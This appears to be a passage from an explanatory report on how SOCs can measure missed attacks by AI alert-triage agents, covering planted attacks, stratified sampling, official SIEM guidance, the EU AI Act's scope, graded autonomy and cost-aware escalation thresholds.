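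The SOC should also record the stage at which each planted attack was missed. An attack may raise no alert, the software may close the alert, or an analyst may dismiss the alert after the software escalates it. Suppose the SOC in the example had planted 60 attacks and ten had raised no alert. Its software would still have escalated 45 of the 50 that did, but the SOC could have caught at most 45 of 60, or 75%. Catching the other ten would require better detection rules, since a triage agent only handles attacks that raise an alert.

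Planted attacks also reveal a drop in sensitivity sooner than random sampling does. Suppose the SOC faces 20 attack alerts a day, and a vendor's update cuts the software's sensitivity from 90% to 50%. With three planted attacks a day, the SOC would see about ten misses in a week, up from two. Reviewers checking a random sample of 100 closures a day would take about 11 days, on average, to find one missed attack, even if they could not see the software's verdicts.

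The two methods work well together. If the SOC plants 50 attacks among the closures that its reviewers check, it can measure how many the reviewers recognise instead of using a figure from a phishing trial. Reviewers who catch 45 of the 50 would need about 3,300 clean reviews to establish a limit of one in a thousand. The random sample may also reveal kinds of attack that nobody thought to plant.

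### Reviewing more where a miss would cost more

A simple random sample consists mostly of the most common alerts, which may be the least important. In stratified sampling, the SOC divides its closures into groups, for example by type of alert and value of the system involved, and draws a random sample from each. The next table compares two ways of dividing 3,000 reviews in a month. The costs are invented, and the limits assume that no review finds a missed attack and that reviewers overlook nothing.

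| Group | Closures a day | Cost of a miss | Simple random sample | Equal samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computers | 8,100 | 1 | 2,700 reviews, up to 9 misses a day | 1,000 reviews, up to 24 misses a day |
| Staff sign-ins and email | 810 | 10 | 270 reviews, up to 9 misses a day | 1,000 reviews, up to 2.4 misses a day |
| Critical systems | 90 | 90 | 30 reviews, up to 9 misses a day | 1,000 reviews, up to 0.3 misses a day |

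With a simple random sample, the SOC could not rule out that its software wrongly closes one in ten of the alerts on its most important systems. With equal samples, it could rule out more than about one miss every three days on those systems, but it would know less about ordinary computers, where the upper limit would rise from 9 misses a day to 24.

Equal samples suit this SOC because the number of closures multiplied by the harm from a miss is the same in each group. If these products differed, the SOC could make the number of reviews in each group proportional to its product, so that the greatest harm undetected misses could be doing would be the same in each group.

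The SOC has to weight each missed attack it finds by the number of closures each review represents. With equal samples, one review represents 243 closures that month for ordinary computers and fewer than three for critical systems. One missed attack found among the ordinary computers therefore suggests about 240 in the month, and one among the critical systems suggests about three. Counting these as two missed attacks would badly underestimate the total.

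A SOC could also make a separate group of the closures in which all the agent's searches returned nothing, since these accounted for a third of the misses by ordinary agents in ALERT-BENCH. But 30 groups would leave only 100 reviews for each, and finding no missed attacks in a group would still leave open the possibility that up to 3% of its closures were missed attacks.

### What official guidance asks for

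In 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre published voluntary SIEM and SOAR guidance with partner agencies from the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and elsewhere, listed in Intelligence Community News' *NSA and partners publish SIEM and SOAR implementation guidance*. The guidance recommends regular exercises, which are close to planted attacks, and suggests occasional tests of new techniques. Its suggested subjects include theft of passwords from a computer's memory, contact with an attacker's server and scanning from inside the network.

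The guidance does not recommend that SOCs review a sample of closed alerts, and it sets no acceptable miss rate. It warns about false negatives but defines them as attacks that raise no alert, which excludes attacks whose alerts are closed by a playbook. A SOC could confirm that every planted attack raises an alert without ever checking whether its triage software then closed that alert. It can fix this just by following each exercise through to the final verdict.

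The guidance also warns that a SOC may accept an intruder's activity as normal if the intruder is already in the network when the SOC establishes what normal activity looks like. In any audit, a reviewer who judges closed alerts against that same picture of normal activity would probably accept it too.

### Does the EU AI Act cover alert triage?

The EU's AI Act comes closer than the guidance to addressing over-reliance on software. Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to enable the people who oversee a system to understand its limitations, monitor its operation and remain aware of automation bias.

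Most alert triage probably falls outside this article. One way for a system to count as high-risk is to be a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as the water or electricity supply. But recital 55 of the Act's explanatory preamble states that components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not qualify, as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. In the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, one example of a system excluded for this reason is software that monitors an energy grid's networks for intruders and alerts security staff.

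That example describes software that raises alerts and works independently of the systems that control the grid. An agent that closes alerts also serves only cybersecurity, so the same reasoning should apply. An agent that could shut down grid equipment would be a harder case. The page still refers to draft guidelines, and the European Commission says the examples in them are not exhaustive and may change.

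The law changed in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined a safety component as one intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. If an agent at a water company closed an alert about an intruder who then tampered with the supply, someone could argue that the agent's failure had endangered health, which would make the agent a safety component. Recital 55 suggests otherwise, but a recital only guides the interpretation of the law, so a water company might want legal advice before relying on it.

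There is still time to settle the question before the relevant EU rules apply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Only one of the technical standards meant to support these rules had appeared by October 2026.

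Under the amended Article 4, organisations that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not those systems are high-risk, though they do not have to guarantee any particular level. For a European SOC, this could reasonably include teaching analysts how often their triage agent is wrong, which requires the SOC to have measured the agent's error rate.

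Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias may not achieve much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and setting cause the bias. In Microsoft's trial, nearly half the analysts accepted a false "harmless" label even though they knew the agent's exact accuracy. A rule requiring organisations to measure missed attacks would be easier to enforce than one about what supervisors are aware of.

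### Graded autonomy

A SOC that has measured its missed attacks can use the results to decide how much its software may do alone. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous. The level for each task depends on the task's complexity and risk, and on how far the SOC trusts the software with it. The paper illustrates the framework with a ChatGPT-based assistant in a simulated SOC, so the demonstration cannot show how many attacks a working SOC would miss at each level.

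The idea is sensible, but a SOC needs a definition of "trust" that it can check, and the limits from stratified sampling could provide one. For example, the SOC in the table might let its software close alerts on critical systems only while the limit stays below one miss every three days, and send all of those alerts back to analysts if a review finds a missed attack. It would also need to restart the count whenever the vendor changed the underlying model.

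Evidence from working SOCs is scarce across this field. Ndichu and colleagues graded 87 core studies of AI for alert screening by the quality of their evidence, and only a small subset involved production or field tests.

### Confidence displays that reflect the cost of a miss

Many tools show analysts the probability that an alert comes from an attack. An analyst may well close an alert marked 20% because it is probably harmless, but this could be a bad decision if missing an attack is much worse than investigating a false alarm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) proposes a display that combines the probability with a recommendation based on how bad each error would be.

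If an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is the cheaper choice when *p* is at least

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. It falls to about 1% if a miss is a hundred times as bad, and to about 0.1% if it is nine hundred times as bad. Closing an alert with a 5% chance of being an attack could therefore be right on an ordinary laptop but wrong on a payment server, where a miss would do more harm.

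The researchers tested this on a public set of network records, with two standard statistical models and a cost ratio of ten to one. Each "display" was in fact a fixed rule for escalating alerts:

| Escalate when the probability is at least | Misses, first model | False alarms, first model | Misses, second model | False alarms, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 27,400 | 12,034 |
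| 70%, to imitate analysts who trust only high scores | 32,490 | 9,285 | 27,509 | 7,681 |
| 9%, after correcting the probabilities | 2,286 | 20,396 | 77 | 18,007 |

The last rule reduced the total cost by more than 80% for both models compared with the 50% rule. A lower threshold catches more attacks by definition, and the simulation shows that lowering it was worthwhile on this data at this cost ratio. But no person saw any of these displays, so the simulation does not show that analysts would follow the recommendation. In Microsoft's trial, analysts trusted the agent's verdicts that alerts were harmless less than the scoring warranted, so they could depart from a recommended threshold in either direction.

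The design also includes a safeguard that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, on the grounds that the model's prediction is uncertain in that range. At this cost ratio the safeguard has no effect, because the 9% threshold already escalates all of those alerts.

Chowdhury and Tanvir have planned an experiment in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would each judge the same alerts under three displays, but have left it for future work. It would record misses, false alarms and decision times, so it could show whether the display changes what people do.

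The method depends on accurate probabilities, particularly very low ones. If a SOC closes alerts on its critical systems whenever the software estimates the risk of an attack at below 0.1%, it has to know that fewer than one in a thousand of those alerts is an attack. By the rule of three, reviewers have to check about 3,000 such alerts and find no attacks to confirm this, and more if they miss some attacks themselves.
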